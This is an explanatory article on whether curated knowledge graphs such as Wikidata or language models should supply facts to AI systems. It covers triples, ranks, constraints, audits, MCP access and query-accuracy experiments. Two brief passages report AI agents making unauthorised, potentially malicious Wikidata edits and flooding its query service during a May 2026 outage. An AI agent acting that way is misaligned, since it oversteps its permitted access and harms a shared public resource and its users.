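# Knowledge graphs and model-generated knowledge stores as sources of trustworthy knowledge for AI systems

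## The two proposals and the question of trust

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts about people, places, organisations and other things as links between them. A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Both can name the capital of Hungary. A person or program has entered the fact in the graph, and a lookup returns it. The model has no such entry and generates "Budapest" from its weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjusted during training.

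AI systems need reliable facts, and two proposals differ on where those facts should come from. One takes them from curated graphs, whose contents people write, select or check under stated rules, and uses the model to handle language. The other lets models hold the facts themselves or write them into their own stores. Under either proposal, sources will sometimes conflict. In his keynote *The Future of Knowledge Graphs in a World of Large Language Models*, Denny Vrandečić (2023) described a birthplace for which Wikidata (a public graph edited by volunteers), Wikipedia, Google and ChatGPT gave conflicting answers. A system with access to all of them still has to decide which one to trust.

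### A knowledge graph in six triples

The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back at least to 1972 but became common after 2012, when Google announced a graph of that name for its search engine. Definitions still differ. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define the term broadly as a graph of data meant to accumulate knowledge of the real world, with nodes for entities and edges for the relations between them. An edge and the two nodes it joins make a triple, a single fact written as subject, relation, object. The six triples below adapt an example from Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*. The Turing Award is the best-known prize in computing.

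- (Manuel Blum, won, Turing Award)
- (Manuel Blum, born in, Caracas)
- (Caracas, part of, Venezuela)
- (Venezuela, part of, Latin America)
- (Silvio Micali, won, Turing Award)
- (Silvio Micali, born in, Italy)

Caracas occurs in two triples but is one node, so a program can start at Blum and follow the links to Caracas, Venezuela and Latin America. That works only if "Caracas" means the same thing each time. Wikidata identifies the city as Q1533 and *Caracas*, an album by Lou Donaldson, as Q5037560. Disambiguation is deciding which of the two a text refers to, and mistakes in it will attach true facts to the wrong things.

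An ontology is the formal description of which kinds of thing a graph contains and how they may relate to one another. It can also carry general rules. One rule for this graph makes "part of" transitive, so that software can add (Caracas, part of, Latin America). Another passes birthplaces upward: anyone born in a place was also born in whatever that place is part of. In logical notation:

born in ∘ part of ⊑ born in

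Here ∘ means following one link and then the other, and ⊑ means that wherever such a path exists, the relation on the right also holds. From this the software derives (Manuel Blum, born in, Venezuela) and (Manuel Blum, born in, Latin America), which nobody entered by hand. The derived facts are only as reliable as the triples and rules they come from. If an editor had entered Caracas as part of Spain, the software would have used the same rule to derive that Blum was born in Spain.

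Now suppose someone wants the Turing Award winners from Latin America. The query has two lines, with ?w standing for the unknown person:

- (?w, won, Turing Award)
- (?w, born in, Latin America)

The first line matches Blum and Micali. The second matches only Blum, through the derived triple. The query engine returns only people who match both lines, which leaves Blum. People usually write such queries in SPARQL, the query language for graphs in RDF, the web's standard format for triples. The position paper by Hogan and colleagues reports how three language models answered the same question. One named Adolfo Guzmán-Arenas, who never won the award. Another listed Micali while giving Italy as his country of birth. The third found no winners. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the example shows a type of error but not how often current models make it.

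### What a missing triple means

The query's answer is complete only with respect to what the graph contains. Suppose a graph records Blum's Turing Award but does not list him as a Fellow of the ACM, the main professional society in computing. Either he is not a Fellow, or he is and nobody has entered the fact. Under the open-world assumption, which suits most large graphs, a missing fact is unknown, not false. Classical databases often make the closed-world assumption instead and treat missing facts as false.

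Neither the open-world nor the closed-world assumption is convenient in every case. The tutorial by Hogan and colleagues gives the example of a tourist board whose graph has no flight between Arica and Viña del Mar. A traveller who asks whether there is one wants a yes or a no. If the board is sure that its flight data are complete, it can declare that part of the graph closed and leave the rest open. Wikidata also lets editors enter two special values, one for "has none" (Elizabeth I had no children) and one for "has one, but we don't know it". Vrandečić proposed a third, "it's complicated", for questions whose answer does not fit into triples. He meant it seriously, as a warning to systems not to rely on the graph for those questions.

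### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers train a language model on trillions of words and word fragments, adjusting its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to whichever one comes next in the text. After enough sentences about Hungary, "Budapest" becomes the likely continuation of "The capital of Hungary is". Parametric knowledge is what the model can state in this way, without looking anything up.

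A language model's knowledge does not behave like a table of entries. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented facts, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had practised beforehand on other facts in five different wordings. Both copies learned the invented facts almost perfectly in the original wording. When prompted with a list item, "Capital of X:", the practised copy gave the right answer for 97.7% of the facts, and the other copy for 0.0%. Even the practised copy was right for only 16.5% when the prompt was "X's capital is".

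Replacing a fact is harder still. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The researchers then rewrote the paraphrases with a new answer and continued training. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a slight form of the same pattern on weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song if it had held the position in the previous or following week than if it was some other top-ten song.

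The training data of large models include most well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of them when given the text that originally led up to the fact. When the same models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33%. The test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions on each fact, two of them reversed. The models did worst on obscure facts, mainly in recalling them. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which training data almost certainly include, so the 95–98% figure may not hold for a company's records or a local archive.

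*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests models on harder questions from business, law, health and other fields. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals, was 67, implying that it got about 12% wrong.

Retrieval avoids some of these problems. A program fetches documents or facts from outside the model, usually with a search engine, and places them in the model's input before it answers. The model can then use facts newer than its training, and its reader can open the source. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from its weights and 73.2% on questions where it could search. The two sets of questions differed, so the gap does not measure how much search helps. Davidson and colleagues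 point out that the model must still choose among the results it finds, and that other models wrote a growing share of them.

A newer design, *Co-LMLM* (2026), keeps factual passages in a separate index instead of having the model memorise them in its weights during pretraining. The model learns when to consult the index.

### The graph supplies the truth

The case for curated graphs starts from the weaknesses above. A machine learning model overfits when it memorises its examples too exactly to generalise. This is normally a fault, but Vrandečić argued in the keynote that exactness is desirable for facts: "We want the system to overfit for truth." He complained that language models make things up, give inconsistent answers, cost a great deal to train and run, and have gaps in the long tail, the many things that few texts mention. Above all, a developer who learns of a mistake may have no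 idea how to fix it. In a graph, an editor can correct a mistake by changing the triple and cover an obscure entity by adding a node.

The model's role is then to handle language. Vrandečić (2024), in *How Knowledge Representation is changing in a world of Large Language Models*, calls language models "good formal translators". For example, when a user asks in plain words for the ten largest cities with a female mayor, the model translates the question into SPARQL and Wikidata returns the list. Vrandečić, who led the creation of Wikidata, acknowledges that it cannot express everything. Even "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system" is awkward to state in it, and for some questions he would rather train the model more.

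In their position paper, Hogan and colleagues compare graphs, language models and search engines on fifteen dimensions. They find that graphs are strongest on precise questions that combine several facts, and of little use for explanations or advice. They also concede that graphs, despite holding billions of facts, cover only a tiny fraction of what is written on the web. They propose sending queries that join several facts to graphs, common-sense questions to language models, and questions about today's news to search engines.

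In *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, Pan, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) describe the choice as a trade-off between precision (getting few things wrong) and recall (leaving few things out). They expect two kinds of use to persist. In "Explicit-Knowledge-First" systems, the graph is the authoritative source and models help to build it. In "Parametric-Knowledge-First" systems, the model generates answers that are grounded in a graph or checked against one.

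Even with a good graph, the model can mistranslate the user's question. If it picks the wrong Caracas or the wrong relation, the query runs without an error and correctly answers a different question. The proposal therefore works only if the graph contains the fact and the model finds it, and putting facts in the graph takes human labour for every part of the world that the system should cover.

### The model holds or writes the store

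The main attraction of the other proposal is that it avoids this work. If a machine can process all the text on the internet, people may not need to spend years putting a fraction of it into triples. A 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues asked in its title whether language models could serve as knowledge bases, and by 2023 Suri and colleagues were announcing the death of knowledge graphs. Pan and colleagues do not go that far, but they supply one of the better arguments for the proposal. Graph builders work hard to reconcile conflicting statements, and training a model does some of this automatically, because the model has to compress everything it is trained on into one set of weights. Nobody fully understands how training settles the conflicts.

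The proposal comes in three forms, and they differ in what a checker has to work with.

The simplest approach keeps the facts in the model's weights and asks the model each time. There is nothing to inspect in advance, and the answer may change with the wording of the question.

In materialization, a program prompts a language model systematically and saves the answers as a database or a set of articles. GPTKB is one such database. People can read, count and sample these statements, but the statements came from the model's weights, so anyone who doubts one has to look for evidence elsewhere.

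In the third form, a model keeps notes on the documents it reads and revises those notes as new documents arrive. A checker can compare a note with its source. The model can misread a document, and it may carry an early misreading into later notes.

In their position paper, Hogan and colleagues reject the idea that models will make graphs obsolete. They warn that the best graphs are held to a standard of 95% or even 99% correctness, that extracted facts fall well short of this, and that adding such facts to a graph would make it less correct. In *On Language Models and Knowledge Bases*, Suchanek raises a longer-term worry about what happens when models write most of the web and later models train on it. An error could then seem to be confirmed by text that derives from the same error.

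### Five questions for any store

Arguments about whether graphs or models are "more reliable" tend to treat several properties as one. The cases that follow separate these properties with five questions about correctness, coverage, transparency, freshness and ease of repair, which are close to the headings Hogan and colleagues used.

1. How accurate is the store? This is the share of its statements that are true. The figure depends on which statements the testers sampled, and on what they did with the unverifiable ones, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.
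2. How complete is it? This is the share of the relevant facts that it contains. Since nobody has a list of all facts, testers measure against some reference list, and a generous or narrow list changes the result.
3. How traceable is it? A traceable statement has provenance, a record of where it came from and who or what checked it. Graph builders can, for instance, keep the triples from each source in a separate named graph, and update or distrust one source without touching the others.
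4. How current is it? What counts is how long a change in the world takes to reach the store, and whether the old value then disappears or carries a mark that it is out of date.
5. Who corrects errors? Someone with write access can repair a triple in seconds. To repair a model, developers have to find the offending training text and train again, with no guarantee that the error goes away.

A store can do very well on one of these and very badly on another. The 2025 position paper gives the example of a chatbot that was asked for ACM Fellows from Europe. It searched six websites and returned five names, all correct, but the ACM's own site listed 201. Its accuracy was therefore 100% and its completeness about 2.5%. When pressed for a full list, the chatbot gave no further names.

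## Wikidata, a public graph edited by volunteers

Wikidata is the largest open knowledge graph on the web. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, hosts it, and the German association Wikimedia Deutschland does most of the development. It opened in October 2012 to give the language editions of Wikipedia a shared store of data. Anyone can edit it, even without an account. Volunteers control the schema as well as the data. For example, they enter the population of Rome and decide whether cities should have a population property.

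Wikipedia's statistics on its sister projects show that Wikidata had 121.9 million content pages and 43,411 active users in June 2026, or about 2,800 pages per active user. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) gives a lower figure of around 24,000 volunteers a month. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikidata at 1.62 billion statements. Much of this content was imported in bulk. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) describes a mixture of imports from specialist databases, imports from Wikipedia and free editing. According to *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026), scholarly articles alone account for more than a billion facts.

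### One statement, from entry to use

The unit of Wikidata is the statement, which has a triple at its centre and several other parts around it. Suppose an editor records the result of Canada's 2021 census. The full statement might look like this:

- Item: Canada, which has the identifier Q16
- Property: population (P1082)
- Value: 36,991,981
- Qualifiers: point in time (P585), May 2021; determination method (P459), census
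- Reference: Statistics Canada's census results, with a web address
- Rank: normal

The item, property and value form the triple, and qualifiers add detail to it. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, repeats an example from the site's help pages in which a triple records Emma Watson as a cast member of the Harry Potter films and a qualifier adds that she plays Hermione Granger. That triple would be true without its qualifier, but other statements need one, such as a population figure, which soon becomes misleading without a date.

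The reference shows where the value came from. The rank matters when there is a second value, as there is for Canada. Statistics Canada also publishes a July 2021 estimate of about 38.2 million, which corrects for people the census missed.

### Two values for one question

Wikidata can hold both numbers, each in its own statement with its own method and reference, so neither editor has to delete the other's work. The statements' ranks then determine which number a query returns.

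Under the rules in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, every statement starts at normal rank, which implies no judgement. Editors give preferred rank to the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, and deprecated rank to values known to be wrong. The simplest query for Canada's population is:

SELECT * { wd:Q16 wdt:P1082 ?value }

Here "wd:Q16" means Canada, and "wdt:P1082" means population, using only the statements with the best rank. The best rank is "preferred" if any population statement has it, and "normal" otherwise.

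| Rank of the census count | Rank of the estimate | What the simple query returns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Both values |
| Normal | Preferred | The estimate |
| Deprecated | Normal | The estimate |
| Deprecated | Deprecated | Nothing |

Neither Canadian figure should be deprecated, since each is accurate for its method. Deprecated rank is for claims that were never true, such as the claim, once made in earnest, that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. Editors keep such claims partly to record how ideas changed, and partly because if someone deletes an error, another editor may find the same bad source and add it again.

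Editors have to keep ranks up to date. A city's current mayor should have preferred rank and former mayors normal rank. If an editor adds a newly elected mayor at normal rank and forgets to demote the predecessor, the simple query keeps returning the predecessor, even though the right answer is in the graph. The rules also forbid editors from using ranks to push their own side of a dispute. They should discuss the dispute on the item's discussion page, and they can add a qualifier naming who disputes the statement.

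A longer query can fetch every value with its rank, date and references. Many programs use the short form, which Wikidata's developers call "truthy". Truthy data keep the value but omit the qualifiers and references, according to a definition on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker. A system that loads only truthy data could receive a population of 38.2 million for Canada with no date, method or source.

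Editors also use qualifiers to mark doubt. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* examines how they do this for museum objects and similar items, for example with the "sourcing circumstances" qualifier. The truthy data leave out these qualifiers too, so an uncertain attribution reaches the program as a plain fact.

### Constraints and vandalism

Contributors write rules, called property constraints, about how to use each property. Under one kind, a property should normally have a single value, and Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* gives place of birth as an example. Others prescribe a format or require links to run both ways, so that if one person's page names a spouse, the spouse's page should name that person. In June 2020 a constraint report listed more than 3,800 marriages that appeared on only one spouse's page.

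Editors can save values that break a constraint. If someone enters a second birthplace for a person, the software saves it and shows a warning, according to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator. Slides from the Data Quality Days (2022), a Wikidata event, quote the community's rule that constraints are "hints, not firm restrictions". This follows from the decision to keep contradictory values. Two sources may disagree about where someone was born, and a rule that rejected the second birthplace would leave out one source's claim.

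Volunteers work through lists of violations and either fix them or accept them as exceptions. Software repairs some of the clearest cases. For example, anything with an identifier in Quebec's register of cultural heritage should be in Canada. A bot called KrBot can add the missing country, but only if the constraint is mandatory and permits a single value, and the item has no other value for that property, according to Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Item*.

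Any editor can easily undo vandalism by restoring an earlier version of the page, but finding it is harder. A constraint will catch a film entered as someone's birthplace, but not the wrong town, because a town is the right kind of thing. Someone has to notice the error, and with 2,800 pages per active user, a mistake in an obscure item may go unnoticed for a long time. Automated editing adds to the number of edits that need checking. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Wikimedia linked OpenAI's agents, programs that act on websites by themselves, to unauthorised and potentially malicious edits.

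### What the audits measured

*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) is the largest check of Wikidata's references. It took a random 20% of Wikidata, or 195.9 million claims, and found at least one reference on 151.6 million of them (77%). Some of the remaining claims are common knowledge that needs no source. Each reference was used for 11 claims on average. About 86% of the references named a source with its own Wikidata item, about 60% linked to a web page, and many did both.

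The sample is large enough that sampling error is small, but the 77% average may not hold for every kind of fact. Bulk imports can attach the same reference to thousands of claims at once, so the share for facts about people or places could be quite different.

A claim's reference may also be a poor one. The 2021 audit assessed whether references were relevant, accessible and authoritative, using features other than the text of the source. *WDV* (2022), by the same researchers, took a step towards checking the text itself by turning triples into sentences that a program can compare with what the source says. The 77% is therefore the share of claims that cite something, and the share that the cited source supports could be lower.

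Peng and colleagues instead checked whether facts have the right types. A type constraint might allow only people and certain other classes of thing to have a "notable work". They counted about 6 million violations in Wikidata, which is less than 1% of its statements. Many of the statements that violate constraints are true. For example, Wikidata flags the statement that the animal actor Max has *The Mask* as a notable work, because the constraint doesn't allow for individual animals. A low violation rate is also weak evidence of truth, because a false statement, such as a wrong date of birth, can still have the right type.

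They found more serious problems in the class hierarchy, which records which classes are kinds of others. Wikidata had 4.2 million classes, 93% of which had no instances. A mistaken link between video works and the technique of video recording placed the "film" class under "condition". A query for all conditions could therefore wrongly return films, even if every fact about those films were correct. Zhao and Takeda found similar errors in the domains they examined, including subclass links that were too general, and traced them to Wikidata's loose editorial policy.

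To clean the hierarchy, Peng and colleagues asked three open language models two questions about each link from a class A to a class B. The first was whether A is a kind of B, and the second was whether B is a kind of A. A yes to only the first question confirmed the link, and a yes to only the second meant that the link ran backwards. If both answers were yes, the classes were equivalent and could be merged, and if both were no, the link could be removed. The researchers took a majority vote among the models, simplified the type constraints to fit the new hierarchy, and kept only facts that satisfied those constraints.

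The cleaning started from Wikidata's truthy data of 9 May 2026, without scholarly articles, external identifiers or entities that lack an English label. That left about 50 million entities and 450 million facts, and the type filter then removed 7% of the facts. The removed facts include both wrong ones and true ones whose types were missing or did not survive the cleaning, so 7% is not Wikidata's error rate. The smaller graph did about as well as the original or better on a range of prediction tasks, except on some clustering scores. Because the models judged one link at a time, the cleaned hierarchy still classifies a book, several steps up, as a kind of state.

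None of these audits checked a random sample of statements against the world to see how many were false, so they do not show whether Wikidata meets the 95% standard for the best graphs.

Coverage is harder still to audit. Hogan and colleagues describe the coverage of knowledge graphs as patchy and sometimes biased, but say curation can reduce the bias over time. Measuring a gender gap requires a baseline. An auditor could compare the share of women among the people in Wikidata with their share of the population, or with their share of the people described in published sources. The second comparison will show a smaller gap if the sources underrepresent women. Gaps between regions raise the same problem. Since Wikidata imports so much from Wikipedia, a region with few Wikipedia articles is likely to start with few items as well.

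*Filling in the Blanks?* separates a Wikidata item's structural content, which machines read, from its descriptive content, the labels and descriptions that people read in their own language. A village can have coordinates and a population in Wikidata but no name in the language its residents speak. Peng and colleagues dropped entities without an English label. Most of these were stars, galaxies and Wikimedia categories, but the rule would also have removed a village with a name only in Amharic.

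Hu and colleagues extracted a database, GPTKB, from a language model and found only 37% of its subjects in Wikidata. This is further evidence of gaps in Wikidata, though the model had invented some of the subjects not found there.

### What a triple costs

In *How much is a triple?*, Paulheim (2018) estimated that entering a triple by hand costs 2 to 6 dollars, and that triples in automatically built graphs are 15 to 250 times cheaper. At the manual rate, Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements would cost 3.2 to 9.7 billion dollars. Wikimedia paid far less because volunteers work for free and programs imported much of the data.

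The estimate matters more for the facts Wikidata still lacks. Twenty hand-made facts about one small village would cost 40 to 120 dollars, so a million villages would cost 40 to 120 million, and someone would have to update the facts that changed. No funder is likely to pay this for every little-known subject. Coverage therefore tends to follow existing databases and the interests of volunteers, which helps explain why Wikidata has so many scholarly articles and galaxies.

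Volunteer time also limits how up to date Wikidata can be. Hogan and colleagues point out that a graph connected to a live feed of sports results or share prices can be as current as any news site. Without such a feed, the checking that makes a graph reliable delays updates. Far more people post about current events on social media than edit Wikidata, so Wikidata can lag behind social media on events that few editors follow.

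### Opening the graph to language models

Until recently, a developer who wanted a language model to use Wikidata had to make it write SPARQL queries. These queries need the right identifiers, and even a model that has learned SPARQL well may invent an identifier that looks real.

On 1 October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland launched the Wikidata Embedding Project to make items easier to find. It had spent a year building the system with the companies Jina AI and DataStax. A program first writes out each item as text. In an example from the presentation *The Wikidata open source knowledge graph, semantic search and AI*, the text for the writer Maya Angelou includes her birthplace, St. Louis, and her spouse, Paul du Feu. A model then turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system also turns a user's question into a vector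 and returns the items with the nearest vectors, combined with the results of an ordinary keyword search.

The vectors cover part of the graph. The project had processed 30 million entries at launch, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025), or about a quarter of the total. By June 2026, the documentation on Wikidata listed vectors in four languages (English, French, Arabic and German) and a default limit of 30 requests a minute.

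Vector search works well for finding items but poorly for getting exact answers. A search for "large cities with female mayors" might return relevant cities, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list or check who is mayor now. In Heise's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, the operators advise developers to find items with the vector search and then query the graph.

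The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools, links the two steps. Through Wikidata's MCP server, a model can search for items, look up properties and relations, and run SPARQL queries. When it needs the identifier for Caracas, it can search for the city and receive Q1533 instead of producing the number from its weights. WikidataCon's *Wikidata MCP* (2025) lists reducing invented identifiers as one of the aims.

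It is not yet known whether the tools make answers more accurate. Wikimedia Deutschland said at the launch that they would reduce hallucinations, and Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, the description of a session at the Wikimania conference in 2026, repeated the aim, but neither gives a measurement. Looking up identifiers should remove one kind of error almost by design, but the model can still choose the wrong property or read a truthy value as if it had no date. Wikimedia Deutschland also presents the system as transparent because developers can cite Wikidata. However, a user who sees only "source: Wikidata" does not know whether the value came from a census or from an anonymous editor who gave no reference.

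Direct access also makes AI systems dependent on a public service that other AI systems can overload. In May 2026, half of outside requests to the Wikidata Query Service timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia said that hundreds of thousands of queries from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage. A program querying one of the six servers could have received an old value most of a day after an editor corrected it.

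### Sourced claims and truth

In his keynote, Vrandečić hoped that graphs would give AI systems the truth. His plan for Wikidata was more modest. In *Wikidata* (2012), he described a database that would hold references for facts instead of the facts themselves, and that would contain contradictory claims. The site's guidelines still follow that plan, and *WDV* quotes their description of Wikidata as "not a database that stores facts about the world".

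If a Wikidata statement is read literally, as a record of what a source said, it can be correct even when the source is wrong. If a census office publishes a wrong total for Canada's population and an editor copies it faithfully, with the date, method and reference, the editor has made no mistake. Wikidata correctly records what the office said, but the population figure is false. An AI system that treats the value as a fact about Canada is also assuming that the office was right.

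Ranks partly indicate which value is true, but they record the editors' consensus, which on a little-known item may be one person's opinion. A statement has no field for how reliable its source is. Editors judge that informally when they choose which sources to cite and which values to prefer. Google's researchers tried to automate this judgement by scoring sources on how accurate their facts are.

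When an AI system takes a claim from Wikidata rather than from a model's weights, someone can check it. A person who doubts the 38.2 million figure can open the statement, see that it is an adjusted estimate and follow the reference. This works only if the statement has a reference and the system has kept that reference. In the 2021 audit, 23% of claims had no reference. For those, a reader can use the page's edit history to see who entered the value and when.

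## Two experiments in which a curated graph supplies the answer

Two experiments on other graphs measured whether a graph makes a model's answers more accurate, which nobody has yet done for Wikidata's new tools. Researchers at the software company data.world had a model answer questions about insurance, once from ordinary database tables and once from a graph of the same data. Google had a model write statistics from memory and put figures from a public graph beside them.

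A graph can supply a correct fact that the model lacks, or it can make it easier to write a correct query over facts the system already has. People often confuse these two benefits. A system needs both correct facts and correct queries, because its answer can be wrong if the stored population figure is wrong or if the query selects a different place named Caracas.

### Insurance questions over tables and over a graph

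Most companies keep their data in relational databases, which are sets of linked tables, and query them in a language called SQL. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested whether a model does better with a knowledge graph on top of such a database. The benchmark uses 13 of the 199 tables in a standard database design for property insurance, with a couple of rows of sample data in each.

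Some of the 43 questions ask for a list, such as all claims with their opening and closing dates, and others ask for a calculation, such as the average time to settle a claim. Within each kind, some need at most four tables and others need more. One of the hardest asks for the total loss on each policy, which means adding up four kinds of payment and reserve across nine tables.

GPT-4 answered every question under two conditions. In one, its prompt contained the definitions of the tables, and it wrote a query in SQL. In the other, its prompt contained an ontology of the insurance business, with classes such as Claim and Policy and relations such as "sold by agent", and it wrote a query in SPARQL. The graph was virtual, meaning that software translated each SPARQL query into SQL and ran it on the same tables. Both conditions therefore drew on the same facts, and the experiment measured only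 how well GPT-4 could query them.

A human expert wrote a reference query for each question, and GPT-4's query counted as right only if it returned the same data. Under this strict test, a query counted as wrong if it contained a syntax error or listed the database's internal identifiers (1, 2) instead of the claim numbers (12312701, 12312702). The test can also be too lenient, because each table has so few rows that a faulty query may return the right ones by luck.

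The researchers repeated the questions many times over about three weeks. On average, GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time in SQL and 54.2% in SPARQL. It never wrote a correct SQL query for 27 of the questions, compared with 5 for SPARQL. The last two columns of the table come from a follow-up experiment in which software checked the SPARQL queries.

| Questions | SQL on the tables | SPARQL on the graph | SPARQL with check and repair | "I don't know" after repair |
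|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, few tables | 25.5% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 12.9% |
| Calculations, few tables | 37.4% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 6.0% |
| Lists, many tables | 0% | 35.7% | 76.3% | 3.5% |
| Calculations, many tables | 0% | 38.5% | 60.6% | 8.4% |
| All | 16.7% | 54.2% | 72.6% | 8.0% |

GPT-4 made different mistakes in the two languages. In SQL, it invented column names, filtered on values that did not occur in the data and joined tables wrongly. In SPARQL, it used existing relations but followed them in the wrong direction or skipped a step between two classes.

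### Rejecting a query that breaks the ontology

Both kinds of SPARQL mistake tend to conflict with the ontology, so software can look for them before running the query. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) built such a check with fixed rules and no language model.

Suppose a user wants all the policies that an agent sold, and the model writes a query with these two lines:

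- (?agent, sold by agent, ?policy)
- (?agent, is a, Agent)

The ontology gives most relations a domain, which is the class their subjects belong to, and a range, which is the class their objects belong to. The domain of "sold by agent" is Policy and its range is Agent, since it links a policy to the person who sold it. The check has four steps.

1. It finds the relation "sold by agent" in the first line and reads off from the second line that the subject, ?agent, is an Agent.
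2. It looks up the relation's domain, which is Policy.
3. It searches the ontology for a chain of subclass links leading from Agent up to Policy and finds none.
4. It fills in a template sentence: the property has domain Policy, but its subject is an Agent, which isn't a subclass of Policy.

The system then sends GPT-4 the faulty query and this sentence and tells it to rewrite the query. A correct rewrite swaps the two ends of the first line. The system checks the new version again, and after three failed repairs it stops and reports that the answer is unknown.

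The check also catches some skipped steps. GPT-4 often linked a claim directly to a policy with the relation "against", as people do in ordinary speech. In this ontology, "against" links a claim to a coverage detail, which belongs to a policy. The range of "against" is PolicyCoverageDetail, so a query that puts a Policy there fails the check.

Step 3 assumes that two classes are separate if no subclass link joins them. On the standard reading, a domain is a rule for deriving new facts, so software that followed it would infer that ?agent is a policy as well as an agent. It would find no contradiction unless the ontology declared that nothing can be both. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that their assumption goes beyond what the ontology guarantees, and argue that simple rules like theirs are enough for most ontologies in industry.

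With the check and the repairs, 72.6% of answers were right, 8% were "I don't know" and 19.4% were wrong. For a company, replacing some wrong answers with "I don't know" may be as useful as the extra right ones. Some of the gain has little to do with meaning, though, because about 30% of the rule violations were in queries that returned an internal identifier instead of the name or number a person would want, and such answers were scored as wrong.

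The check probably also rejected some correct queries. Only 42.9% of queries passed it at the first attempt and gave the right answer, whereas the same prompt without a check scored 54.2% in the first experiment. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the check stopped about one correct query in five, and the repair step then had to recover them. The repair step is also risky because its prompt contains neither the user's question nor the ontology, so GPT-4 can produce a query that satisfies every rule but answers a different question.

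### How much the check catches with newer models

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested ontology checks on UniProt, a public graph of proteins. Seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 210 questions three times each using SPARQL queries. The researchers compared every flag raised by the checks with the known correct answer to count both false alarms and errors caught.

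The check based on UniProt's own curated ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, so it was hardly more precise than flagging at random. Orzechowski and colleagues also ran the rules from the 2024 paper, and these flagged most answers, both correct and wrong.

Two annotators examined 32 of the false alarms and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of these, the query used a term that appears in the data but that the ontology does not declare. In the other 11, the check treated a missing type as a violation. Curators had also made plain errors, such as declaring that one property takes decimal numbers when all 139 of its values in the data are whole numbers.

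The misses have a different cause. Most of the missed answers that the annotators examined came from queries that followed a wrong path through the graph or used a wrong filter. For example, a model asked who founded Dublin might query for people whose birthplace is Dublin. People have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, so every type fits and the query passes. Type rules cannot catch such errors, even with a perfect ontology, because the query is valid but answers a different question.

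The check's value depends on how often the model is wrong. At the pooled rates above, if 46% of 1,000 answers are wrong, as in the first insurance experiment, the check flags about 87 wrong answers and 91 correct ones. If only 5% are wrong, it flags about 9 wrong answers and 160 correct ones. Retries did little harm, since models changed only about 1% of the flagged correct answers to wrong ones, and they fixed 28% of the flagged wrong ones. At a 5% error rate, though, retries would fix two or three answers and make one or two correct ones wrong. Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% of these questions correctly with no ontology, and the check improved its score by 0.3 points.

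The comparison with the insurance benchmark is limited in two ways. The insurance ontology is small, and the same people wrote both it and the mapping to the data, so mismatches between the two were less likely. Most of the UniProt questions came from templates, and Sonnet was far less accurate on a separate human-written set, although its flags still beat random ones on the human-written UniProt questions.

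The UniProt study also weakens the case for curation. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ontologies from a summary of the data in which the researchers had replaced all the names with meaningless codes. The ontologies cost less than a dollar each and flagged only 1.8% of correct answers, but they caught just 5% of the wrong ones. A developer who wants few false alarms may do better with an ontology that a model derives from the data than with the one experts published.

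### Sellers and old models

The insurance results come from people with a commercial interest in them. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob all worked at data.world, which sells a data catalogue built on a knowledge graph, and they end the paper by advising companies to invest in a knowledge graph platform. The check and repair steps were already part of a commercial product when Allemang and Sequeda published their results.

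In their favour, the researchers published the database, the questions and the reference queries so anyone could rerun the test. Two companies have done so with newer models. Both have their own products to promote, but they compete with data.world rather than depend on it.

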